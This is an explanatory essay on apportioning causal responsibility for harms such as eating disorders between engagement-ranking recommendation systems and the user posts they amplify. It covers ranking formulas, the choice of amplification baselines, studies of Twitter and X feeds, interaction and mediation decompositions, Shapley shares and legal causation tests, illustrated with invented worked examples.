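# Apportioning causal responsibility between AI amplification and human-created content

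## What happens between a human post and a harm

Social media services, video sites and search engines use AI systems to choose which posts, videos and articles each user sees. Some of this material harms people who see it, as when a teenager copies a dangerous diet from a video. Such a harm has at least two causes: the human-made content, meaning anything produced by people other than the system's operator, and the AI system that selected it. Often neither would have caused the harm alone. Apportioning causal responsibility means estimating how much of the harm is due to each. Courts need these estimates when an injured user sues a platform, and legislators need them when they consider restricting recommendation algorithms.

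The system usually contributes by amplifying content, which means giving it more exposure than it would get under a stated baseline. A common baseline is the chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without making any predictions.

### From the author to the screen

When a woman posts about a ten-day fast and the weight she lost, the service stores her post. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophy paper on recommendation, describes four stages that follow, drawing on an earlier description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. First, moderation software removes or flags items that break the service's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest a particular user. A ranking model scores each candidate by how engaging that user will probably find it. Finally, re-ranking adjusts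 the list as a whole, for instance so that one author does not fill the top.

The numbers vary between services, but the general process varies much less. X, formerly Twitter, describes two sources of candidates in its published code: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that its software finds elsewhere on the site. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an August 2026 blog post about that code, counts a few thousand candidates at the start of a request, 50 after scoring and 35 in the finished feed. Followed accounts can still supply most of what people see. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta and Beena, 2026) reports that a member's own network accounts for over 70% of impressions on LinkedIn (an impression is one showing of one post to one user). But the fasting post's author is a stranger to most users, so the post reaches them only if candidate generation picks it out or someone shares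 it.

Exposure is what the user actually saw, which is only part of what the service had available. It is separate from the post's effect on her. After seeing the post, she may scroll past, reply, or just pause for twelve seconds. The service records this reaction and uses it to choose later posts, so the chain is a loop, and a harm may come from one pass through it or from several months of passes.

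### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking orders content by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, like, comment or share. A model predicts each action separately, for this user and this post. Software then multiplies every prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper from Meta, write the formula for Instagram's feed as

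$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(c)$$

where $c$ is a candidate post, $p_j(c)$ is the prediction for action $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight on that action. (The deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms, which they set aside.) LinkedIn's feed follows the same pattern. There the actions include a like, comment or share, and "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time, as *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) explains.

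X's code includes the actual weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the August values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Some weights are negative. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code, puts the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2. As JOPR points out, each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will act, and the formula does not count replies a post has already received. Hutchinson's description of the weights as points per action is therefore misleading. Rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise barely affect the score.

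Here are three posts competing for the top of one user's feed. The probabilities are invented; the weights, in brackets, are X's from August.

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copied link (20) | "Not interested" (−43.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former colleague's holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.227 |
| A newspaper's report on a hospital closure | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.154 |
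| A stranger's account of a ten-day fast | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.352 |

For the fasting post, the sum is 0.025 + 0.300 + 0.200 − 0.173 = 0.352. The user is six times as likely to like the photograph, but she is more likely to argue with the fasting post or send it to somebody, and those actions carry more weight. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the fasting post's score to 0.264, still the highest.

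No term in this sum measures whether fasting for ten days is dangerous. Real formulas account for somewhat more. X's uses about sixty predictions, compared with four in the example, and Brown reproduces a simplified formula that subtracts points for probable clickbait and low-quality news. A platform can therefore rank a type of content lower if it can detect that content and has a reason to do so.

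The weights also change over time. By early December, on Mick's reading, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen to −55.72. If the example uses those two values and everything else stays the same, including the posts and the users' tastes, the photograph scores 0.277 and the discounted fast scores 0.234, which reverses the order of the top two. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of an earlier release of the code that platforms adjust their weights frequently, so a published table soon goes out of date. Anyone estimating the system's part in an injury needs the weights from the time of the injury, which may not be the published ones.

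### Selecting, ranking and paraphrasing

Candidate generation and scoring affect a post in different ways. Candidate generation determines whether the post can appear in the feed at all. Without it, the user might never have come across the stranger's post about fasting. Scoring determines how prominent the post is by ranking it against the other candidates. Posts in first and thirtieth place are both in the feed, but many users will stop scrolling before they reach the thirtieth.

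A chatbot or a search engine's AI summary paraphrases, producing new sentences from pages that people wrote. Suppose the woman mentioned that a doctor monitored her throughout, but the summary gives the ten-day plan and leaves the doctor out. No human wrote that advice in that form. When a system only selects or ranks posts, the author's words stay the same, so one can at least point to the post and ask what the system did with it. The wording of a paraphrase comes from both the author and the system, and a reader may never see the original.

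### Cause as a difference between two worlds

Saying that X's August weights caused the user to see the fast first means that she did see it first and that, with different weights and everything else the same, she would not have. A cause in this sense is a difference between two states of the world, only one of which happens. Someone has to estimate the other, the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people if only that cause had been different.

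How much the August weights contributed depends on what they are compared with. They moved the fasting post up one place relative to the December weights. They had a much larger effect relative to a chronological feed of followed accounts, which would not have included a stranger's post.

A simulation can compare the same platform under different scoring rules. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes an artificial version of X in which only the scoring rule varies, so any difference in how far a post travels must come from that rule. But everything else is simulated too. A post with the median score gets a fixed average number of exposures, and other posts get more or fewer in proportion to their scores, up to 50,000, whereas real audiences may not grow so regularly.

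Comparing real users who received many recommendations of some material with those who received few is unreliable because of confounding, which arises when another factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Users who like extreme material search for it themselves, and recommenders also offer it to them.

Comparing harm rates between users who did and did not get recommendations can badly mislead. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are already interested in extreme fasting, and the system recommends fasting posts to 160 of them and to 80 of the other 800. Suppose also that the recommendations have no effect. A quarter of the interested users come to harm anyway, because they find the material on their own, and one in forty of the others also come to harm. Then 42 of the 240 users who got recommendations come to harm, or 17.5%, compared with 28 of the 760 who did not, or 3.7%. The harm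 rate is nearly five times as high among users who got recommendations, even though the recommendations have no effect.

The obvious repair is to compare users who have the same taste. Among the 200 users with the taste, the rate of harm is 25% with or without recommendations, so the apparent effect disappears. But researchers can observe only behaviour, which is a poor guide to taste. Brown lists several reasons a user might stop on a video for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos, have noticed only that this one was flashy, hate it, or not have been watching because her spouse was talking to her.

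Worse, the system may have created the user's tastes. If six months of recommendations created her interest in fasting, comparing her only with people who share that interest removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. Adjusting for past behaviour can therefore understate the system's part, although failing to adjust can overstate it.

Evidence from inside a platform suggests that what users are shown is closely tied to what they were already like. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's prediction of whether a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the two measures put every case in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) The equivalent figure for following an account was only 0.15. These figures concern general habits of liking and following,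 not a taste for extreme material, and they are not causal estimates. But they show that some of the predictions that determine exposure depend heavily on the user's past behavior, which is the condition under which a naive comparison goes wrong.

### Exposure, harm and blame

People arguing about algorithms often treat three questions as one: how much the algorithm changed exposure to a post, how much that exposure changed the harm, and who is to blame.

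Suppose engagement ranking increases the fasting post's audience from 1,000 viewers to 5,000. The platform's engineers could measure that increase in exposure without knowing anything about eating disorders. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how the post affects the people who see it. If it injures one viewer in 2,000, the 4,000 extra viewers mean two extra injuries.

That multiplication assumes that the extra viewers resemble the original ones, which is doubtful because the ranking model picked them for being likely to react. If the post injures one in 500 of them, the count is eight. But they may be people who would have searched for fasting advice that evening anyway and found something just as bad, in which case the true number is close to zero. A large increase in exposure could therefore cause a lot of harm or almost none.

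No experiment measures blame. The woman who wrote the post is a cause of all these injuries, and so is whoever sold the viewers their phones. Whether someone who caused an injury deserves blame depends on what they could foresee, what they owed the people who got hurt, and what else they could have done. Two people might therefore agree on the figure of two extra injuries and still disagree about who should pay.

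The viewer's choice to watch also settles little, because people evidently watch things that they would, on reflection, prefer not to. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set screen-time limits for themselves that were hard to override. Though they weren't paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them, and they kept this up into the experiment's final weeks.

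In the United States, a great deal of money depends on the answers about exposure and harm because of Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. The law will usually shield a platform if the injury came from a stranger's words, but the injured user may have a claim if it came from something the platform itself did. Courts have not settled whether a recommendation counts as the platform's own conduct. After a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health, Meta argued that Section 230 defeated her case because she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge let the verdict stand in June 2026. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that it was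 worth $6 million, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that it rested on the companies having designed their services to be addictive. Much larger sums depend on the same distinction. Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed 2,400 addiction suits to proceed without ruling on Section 230, and that Meta was facing a $1.4 trillion demand in a case involving four states.

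## Choosing what to compare the algorithm with

The claim that an algorithm amplified a post has no definite meaning without a baseline, and people often leave the baseline out. Keller's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) describes the view, popular in debates about regulation, that platforms are responsible for what they choose to amplify but not for what their users say. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) notes that several bills in the US Congress and a draft of the European Union's Digital Services Act used the word without defining it precisely. A judge applying such a law would have to choose the baseline, and that choice could decide the case.

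### The amplification ratio

The usual measure is the amplification ratio. For a type of content $x$,

$$A(x) = \frac{\text{share of impressions that are } x \text{ under the system}}{\text{share of impressions that are } x \text{ under the baseline}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the system shows more of the content than the baseline would, and a ratio below 1 means it shows less. Many studies subtract 1 and report the result as a percentage, so 2 becomes +100% and 0.5 becomes −50%.

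Suppose posts about extreme fasting make up 2% of a service's ranked feed. They would make up 1% of a chronological feed, and they make up 4% of what the same users choose through searches and subscriptions and 0.2% of all uploads. The ranked feed's share is therefore 2, 0.5 or 10 times the baseline, depending on which baseline is used. An injured user's lawyer could truthfully say that the algorithm shows fasting posts at ten times the rate at which people upload them, and the company's lawyer could truthfully reply that it shows them at half the rate at which users seek them out.

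A ratio of shares also leaves out volume. If the ranked feed keeps a user scrolling through 150 posts a day and the chronological feed only 100, she sees three fasting posts a day instead of one, so her exposure triples although the ratio of shares is 2. The number of posts probably matters more to an injury than their share of the feed. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich define amplification by numbers of impressions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023).

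### The candidates

| Baseline | Question | Who tends to favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | What does ranking add to the user's choice of accounts? | Academic auditors, legislators |
| Most-popular list | What does tailoring the feed to each user add? | Researchers who build recommenders |
| Random sample of uploads | How far does the feed depart from what people post? | Critics of platforms |
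| The user's own searches and subscriptions | Do users get more of this than they look for? | Platforms defending themselves |
| The user's stated preferences | Do users get more of this than they say they want? | Researchers designing other ways to rank |
| Previous version of the algorithm | Did a particular change make things worse? | Platforms' engineers |
| No platform at all | What does the whole service do to people? | People who blame the service as a whole |

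The last column is a generalisation, and people switch when another baseline suits them better.

Some of these baselines don't exist on some services. Stray and colleagues point out that a chronological feed of every new item on YouTube or Spotify would be essentially useless. On Facebook, there are many possible chronological feeds, because someone would have to decide whether to include posts from the user's groups or posts that her friends have commented on.

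Comparing feeds with a random sample of uploads makes almost anything popular look amplified, because popular posts make up a far larger share of feeds than of uploads. If the share of fasting posts in feeds is 10 times their share of uploads, that is alarming only if the ratios for knitting and football are much lower. Comparing feeds with a list of the most popular posts is also biased, because a post may be popular because the algorithm promoted it earlier.

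Personalisation can also look good against these two baselines. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, matched 32,604 films and 306,111 works of fan fiction with warnings about content such as gore and abuse. For 1,000 users of each collection, they compared how often the warnings appeared in 100 recommendations and in the user's own history. The personalised recommenders amplified the warnings least. The most-popular list amplified them most for films, and random selection amplified them most for fan fiction. A company could therefore have chosen either baseline and reported that personalisation protects people, although film ratings and fan fiction are very different from a feed that ranks posts by engagement.

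The user's own choices are a natural baseline for researchers who suspect that demand explains most exposure. They can estimate the effect of those choices by comparing real users with counterfactual bots, automated accounts that copy a user's history and then follow only recommendations. But the platform also ranks search results and suggests accounts, so it partly shapes what users choose for themselves.

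If the algorithm is compared with no platform at all, the baseline has no impressions, so the ratio has no denominator. Researchers would instead have to estimate how often the user would have come across fasting advice in magazines or from friends. This baseline also removes both the human-made posts and the ranking, so it can't separate their effects.

Even studies of the same service can use the same term for different comparisons. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) calculates an "amplification ratio" for authors on X by comparing what left- or right-leaning monitoring accounts saw with what politically balanced ones saw. If X promoted an author equally to everyone, this ratio would show no amplification, however strong the promotion.

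### Measurements on Twitter and X

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed so that it could monitor the new algorithm. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared that group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. They studied tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Their measure was reach, meaning the number of users in each group who encountered at least one of a party's tweets on a given day. (An encounter required half the tweet to be on screen for half a second.)

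Ranking increased the reach of every major party studied, but not equally. In Canada the increase was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. But when the increase was calculated for each politician separately, it showed no association with party.

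Both results can be true because reach counts each user once. Suppose a party has two politicians, each of whom reaches 100 users in a chronological feed and 200 in a ranked one. If they started with the same 100 readers and ranking showed them to separate audiences, the party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an increase of 300%. If they started with separate readers and ranking showed both of them to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200. Each politician's own reach increases by 100% in both cases. The figure therefore depends on what one counts as well as on the baseline.

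Huszár and colleagues thought their figures were probably too low, because users on the chronological feed still saw tweets shared by people with ranked feeds, which made the two groups more alike. Twitter also kept suggesting accounts for the chronological users to follow. The study describes an earlier version of the service, which has since changed its name, owner and algorithm, but few researchers have had as good a baseline.

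Greater reach might simply mean that users got more of what they wanted. To test this, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with two baselines in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated these roughly twenty tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant wanted most.

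Readers judged 11.6% of the tweets in the ranked feed to be hostile towards the other political side, compared with 8.5% in the chronological feed, a ratio of 1.36. The ranked feed was also angrier and more hostile than the feed built from stated preferences. Participants liked its tweets slightly better overall than the chronological ones, but liked its political tweets less.

The second baseline matters because a company can explain away results from the first by arguing that people who follow a politician prefer her angrier tweets but have no way to request them. The participants' answers only partly count against this argument, because their preferred feed contained less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side. The test was also narrow, because the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets.

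More recent studies have measured the feeds on X. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) captured the first 100 posts that participants in a summer 2023 experiment on political attitudes would see in each feed. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days in November 2024, starting on presidential election day. An AI model operated each account according to a fixed persona and divided its sessions equally between the two feeds.

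| Content | Study | Chronological | Ranked | Ratio | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to the other political side | Milli and colleagues | 8.5% | 11.6% | 1.36 | +3.1 |
| Conservative | Gauthier and colleagues | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 | +2.5 |
| From news outlets | Gauthier and colleagues | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 | −15.4 |
| Toxic | Morosini and colleagues | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.39 | +1.5 |
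| Political | Morosini and colleagues | 38.0% | 43.4% | 1.14 | +5.4 |

Measuring how much extra material reached a user requires the difference as well as the ratio. Toxic posts have the highest ratio in the table but the smallest change in percentage points, about one extra toxic post in every 65 posts. Political posts have a ratio of only 1.14, yet ranking added more than five of them per hundred posts.

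Averages can also misrepresent what a particular user sees. Morosini and colleagues found that toxic posts were 80% more common in the ranked feed for accounts with left-leaning personas, while accounts with right-leaning personas had no significant increase. The accounts were all new and the period was unusually political, so these figures may not hold for people who have used X for years. But such a large difference between the two groups is a reason to distrust any single ratio for a whole platform.

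### Is a chronological feed neutral?

All of these Twitter and X comparisons except *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* use a chronological feed. Stray and colleagues object that such a feed isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and can contain more borderline material than a sophisticated ranking would. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed by making each followed account's visibility strictly proportional to how much it posts. Under that rule, if a user follows 100 accounts, one of which posts fifty times a day and the others once each, the busy account fills a third of her feed (50 posts out of 149). If that account posts about fasting, the ranked feed might well show her fewer fasting posts than the chronological feed would, and the company could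 take credit for the reduction.

Lum and Lazovich raise what seems to me a harder problem to fix.

A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, and the platform influences that by suggesting accounts and ranking search results. In one simulation of 100 accounts with the same range of interests, the algorithm favoured some accounts, and users followed each account they were shown with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, the follow lists were so skewed towards the favoured accounts that a comparison with the chronological feed showed no amplification. If the follow lists had formed without this bias, the same comparison would have shown strongly favoured accounts getting about four times as many impressions as in the chronological feed.

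Real people don't follow accounts at random, but X can still influence whom they follow. Gauthier and colleagues moved some users from the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks. By the end, those users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting, although the sample was small. Morosini and colleagues ran accounts whose follows came from X's own page of suggestions, so X had shaped their baseline before the study began. Where recommendations have built the follow list, the ratio can still accurately measure what ranking adds today, but it will understate the platform's effect over the years.

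One response is to use no baseline. For overtly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich suggest counting how many people see it. Lazar's *Lecture II* (2024) proposes a scale from zero to one for how widely a platform distributes a post. The platform might show it only to people who visit the author's profile, to followers, or to everyone. Such measures may be enough for a safety team that wants to reduce exposure. But a total includes exposures that would have happened without the algorithm, so it can't show how much of a harm the algorithm caused.

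A baseline needn't be neutral. Stray and colleagues recommend replacing "X is amplified" with a statement that X had a certain percentage more reach in one named system than it would have had in another. Such a statement can be true even if both systems are unfair. The busy fasting enthusiast is then part of the alternative, as he would be if the user switched feeds. Twitter users could switch, which Milli and colleagues gave as a reason for choosing the chronological baseline.

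### Matching the baseline to the decision

If a baseline needn't be neutral, the choice must depend on what the estimate is for. A workable rule is to compare the system with whatever would replace it if the decision the estimate informs went the other way.

For a redesign, the baseline is usually the version now running, because an engineer deciding whether to launch a new ranking model needs to know what users will get if she doesn't. This comparison can't be used to judge the platform as a whole. If both versions devote 2% of the feed to fasting posts, the ratio between them is 1, however much harm those posts do.

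For regulation, the baseline is what platforms would do under the proposed law. If the law requires them to offer a chronological feed, the right comparison is that feed, and only for the users who would choose it. In the 2023 experiment on X, only 24% of participants were using a chronological feed beforehand. If the law bans personalised recommendations but allows ranking by popularity, a list of the most popular posts is a closer comparison. Under either law, people will also change what they post, which a comparison of today's feeds leaves out.

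For damages, the baseline is the feed the user would have had if the platform had met its legal duties. If the alleged wrong was recommending fasting posts to a child, the comparison is the same ranked feed without those recommendations, which might still include fasting posts from accounts she followed. If the alleged wrong was ranking by engagement at all, a chronological feed is a reasonable candidate. The estimate should start from the user's follow list and history on the day the wrongful conduct began, because anything followed later may have resulted from that conduct. A random sample of uploads will rarely be the right baseline, since no legal duty is likely to require a platform to show users posts at random.

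## Dividing a harm between causes that need each other

Once the baseline is fixed, an investigator can estimate how many injuries would not have happened if the platform had replaced its ranking. She can do the same for the human-made content. The two estimates usually overlap, because some injuries required both causes.

Imagine four versions of a service, each used by 10,000 similar people for a year. Two carry posts about extreme fasting and two don't. In each pair, one version ranks posts by engagement and the other shows them in chronological order. The table gives the number of users of each version who develop an eating disorder.

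| | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No fasting posts | 100 | 120 |
| Fasting posts | 150 | 300 |

The real service has both the posts and the ranking, so 300 of its users come to harm. Of these, 100 would have come to harm even with neither, which leaves an excess of 200 to explain.

### Why the shares add up to 165%

A cause's excess share is the fraction of a harm that would disappear if someone removed that cause and left the rest in place. Replacing the ranking with a chronological feed cuts the number of harmed users from 300 to 150. That prevents 150 injuries, or 75% of the excess. Removing the fasting posts and keeping the ranking cuts the number from 300 to 120, which prevents 180 injuries, or 90%. The two shares add up to 165%.

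Both figures are correct, but nobody could get both benefits in full. Once the ranking is removed, removing the posts can prevent only the 50 excess injuries that remain.

Compared with the version with neither cause, ranking alone adds 20 injuries and the posts alone add 50. The other 130 injuries, called the interaction, occur only when both causes are present. Removing either cause prevents all 130, so they count towards both shares.

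The percentages also depend on the denominator. As fractions of all 300 injuries, the shares are 50% and 60%, which are lower but still add up to more than 100%. An expert who gives a percentage should say what total it refers to.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a disease has several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids it by calculating weights for classes of mechanism instead of for single causes, so that the weights add up to 100%. On that principle, 10% of the excess in the table is due to ranking alone, 25% to posts alone and 65% to the two together. For many purposes this is the best answer available, because it shows the part that the two causes share.

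Shares can also fail to add up because of a calculation error. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which nobody has both exposures, so they can't interact. One exposure doubles the risk of cancer and affects 20% of people, and the other triples it and affects 30%. Applying a standard formula to each exposure separately gives 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% in total, but removing both would prevent only about 44% of cases. The total is too high because each calculation treats everyone without that exposure as having the lowest risk, including people with the other exposure. Counting the cases directly gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct total. An expert who takes the effect of ranking from one study and the effect of content from another could easily make the same mistake.

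### What the interaction consists of

Writing $h$ for the number of harmed users, with the first subscript for ranking and the second for posts, the interaction is

$$h_{11} - h_{10} - h_{01} + h_{00} = 300 - 120 - 150 + 100 = 130$$

This measures interaction by addition. Measuring it by multiplication can give a different answer about whether causes reinforce each other. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos and 4.5% for those with both exposures. The joint effect is about three percentage points larger than the sum of the separate effects. But the two exposures together multiply the risk by 41, less than the 52 obtained by multiplying the separate risk ratios.

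The additive scale is the right one for apportioning injuries, because differences on it are numbers of people. VanderWeele and Knol point out that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives than starting with non-smokers' homes, the order implied by the ratios. In the invented table, replacing the ranking prevents 150 injuries where fasting posts circulate and 20 where they don't.

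The sufficient-component-cause model, which the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976, helps to explain who the 130 are. In this model, a disease occurs when a set of component causes is complete, and the same disease can have many such sets. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, gives the example of a heart attack. In a younger woman the set might include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man's might include neither. Every component of a set is necessary for that set to cause the disease. As *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, drinking contaminated water isn't enough to give someone cholera, but if the water is part of a complete set, that set wouldn't cause cholera without it.

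For one user of the imaginary service, the set might consist of the fasting posts, a feed that keeps showing them to her and a history of dieting. A user with a stronger predisposition might be harmed by the posts alone. The first user's whole injury could be attributed to each of the three components, since she would have stayed well if any one had been missing. If the table had a third dimension for dieting history, that cause would have a large excess share too, and the total might rise well above 165%. The total has no upper limit, because it rises with the number of causes required for each injury.

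The table doesn't determine exactly how many users needed both causes. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, classify people by what would have happened to them under all four combinations of the two causes. If neither cause protects anyone, their formulas imply that between 130 and 150 of the harmed users needed both, and that up to 20 would have been harmed by either one alone. The interaction is the difference in size between these two groups, so 130 and 0 produce the same table as 150 and 20. The assumption about protection might fail on a real platform, for instance if ranking also showed some users advice about recovery.

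Ranking may also have helped cause injuries that would have happened anyway. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins's distinction between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure helped produce the disease. If the ranked feed made a user ill in March, but a friend's advice would have made her ill by June, she is an etiologic case but not an excess one. Yearly totals leave her out of ranking's contribution because she would have become ill that year either way.

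### When ranking also delivers the content

So far the two causes have been independent, because the rows describe whether the service carries fasting posts at all. Luo and colleagues require this independence. But ranking affects which users see the posts. If "content" means what a user saw, ranking partly causes it, which makes content a mediator, a step through which ranking causes harm.

According to *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, analysing mediation and interaction separately gives inaccurate results when the same variable both mediates a cause's effect and interacts with that cause. The guide recommends VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which splits the effect into the parts due to mediation alone, interaction alone, both, and neither.

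The four numbers in the table stay the same, but the rows now divide users by whether they saw any fasting posts. If 20% of users see such posts in the chronological feed and 60% in the ranked one, the chronological feed harms 110 users per 10,000 and the ranked feed harms 228, so ranking adds 118.

| How ranking does harm | Calculation | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Without any fasting posts | 120 − 100 | 20 |
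| By worsening the effect of posts the user would have seen anyway | 130 × 0.2 | 26 |
| By showing her the posts and also worsening their effect | 130 × 0.4 | 52 |
| By showing her posts that would have harmed her in any feed | 50 × 0.4 | 20 |

The middle two rows involve interaction and come to 78 injuries, or 66% of the effect. The bottom two involve mediation and come to 72, or 61%. A company that argued its algorithm only delivers other people's posts would be describing the last row, which is 17% of the effect.

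These figures have a causal meaning only if no unmeasured factor influences both what users see and whether they become ill, and if ranking itself doesn't change any factor that influences both. For example, if the ranked feed lowers a user's mood, and low mood makes her both look for fasting posts and stop eating, the decomposition will put some injuries in the wrong row. This seems quite likely on a real platform.

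### Averaging over the orders

Sometimes a court or an insurer needs two shares of the harm that add up to the whole, with no separate share for the interaction. The best-known method is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group produces among its members. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, recommend it to courts dividing damages among several wrongdoers.

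A cause's Shapley share is the average harm it adds across every order in which the causes could be introduced. Two causes have only two possible orders, and the original table, whose rows describe what the service carries, gives the added harm for each.

| Order | Added by ranking | Added by posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, then posts | 20 | 180 |
| Posts, then ranking | 150 | 50 |
| Average | 85 | 115 |

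With two causes, the averaging gives each cause what it does alone plus half of the interaction, which is 20 + 65 = 85 for ranking and 50 + 65 = 115 for the posts. Ranking's share of the excess is therefore 42.5% and the posts' share is 57.5%.

The method assumes that both orders deserve equal weight, regardless of which one actually occurred. People have to write posts before software can rank them, so a strictly chronological account would instead assign 50 injuries to the posts and 150 to ranking. Advertisers have long used a rule of this type, which Luo and colleagues describe as last-click attribution. It gives all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked.

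Luo and colleagues reach the Shapley figures with a different method. They assign an injury wholly to a cause that was responsible on its own, and half to each cause if the injury required both or if either would have been enough. The sizes of these groups are unknown, but they cancel out of the formula. Applied to the table, the formula attributes 85 of the 300 injuries to ranking, 115 to the posts and 100 to the users' background risk.

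Less obviously, the shares also depend on how the causes are listed. Suppose the platform contributes through two design features, ranking and notifications, and neither has any effect without the other. Listing them as separate causes gives each of the three causes a third of the interaction and raises the platform's combined share from 42.5% to 53.3%, even though the facts about the injuries are the same. A plaintiff's expert therefore has a reason to list design features separately, and a defendant's expert has a reason to list types of content separately. One remedy is to list parties instead of features, but that is a legal choice.

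### Tests for whether something was a cause

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If it would not have, the conduct is a but-for cause. Ranking is a but-for cause of 150 of the injuries in the table, and the posts are a but-for cause of 180. The overlap is not a problem at this stage, because two people can each be a but-for cause of the same injury.

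The test fails when either cause would have been enough on its own. For example, two services might recommend the same fasting plan to the same users, when either recommendation alone would have caused all the harm.

| | Service B doesn't recommend it | Service B recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Service A doesn't recommend it | 100 | 300 |
| Service A recommends it | 300 | 300 |

There are still 200 excess injuries, but all of them would still occur if only one service stopped recommending the plan. Both excess shares are therefore zero, and the interaction is −200. Each company could truthfully tell a court that its own recommendations made no difference. Law teachers usually illustrate this problem with two fires that merge and burn down a house.

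The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for such cases. Under this test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Service A's recommendation and a user's vulnerability form such a set. Without the recommendation, the set would not be enough, so Service A is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to Service B. The test is close to Rothman's model, and *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, notes that similar models arose in philosophy and law.

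On the original table, NESS correctly excludes ranking as a cause of harm to users who would have been harmed by the posts alone but not by ranking alone. This repairs the but-for test, but it doesn't divide the harm, because NESS only classifies each factor as a cause or not. On the ranges from Luo and colleagues, ranking is a cause of 150 to 170 of the excess injuries and the posts are a cause of 180 to 200.

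In philosophy and computer science, some researchers have tried to define causation by degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter is less responsible for the result than if the vote had been 6–5. Their degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make this cause decisive. In a 6–5 vote every winning vote is already decisive, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6. Each of the two services gets 1/2, because one change, stopping the other service, would make its own recommendation decisive.

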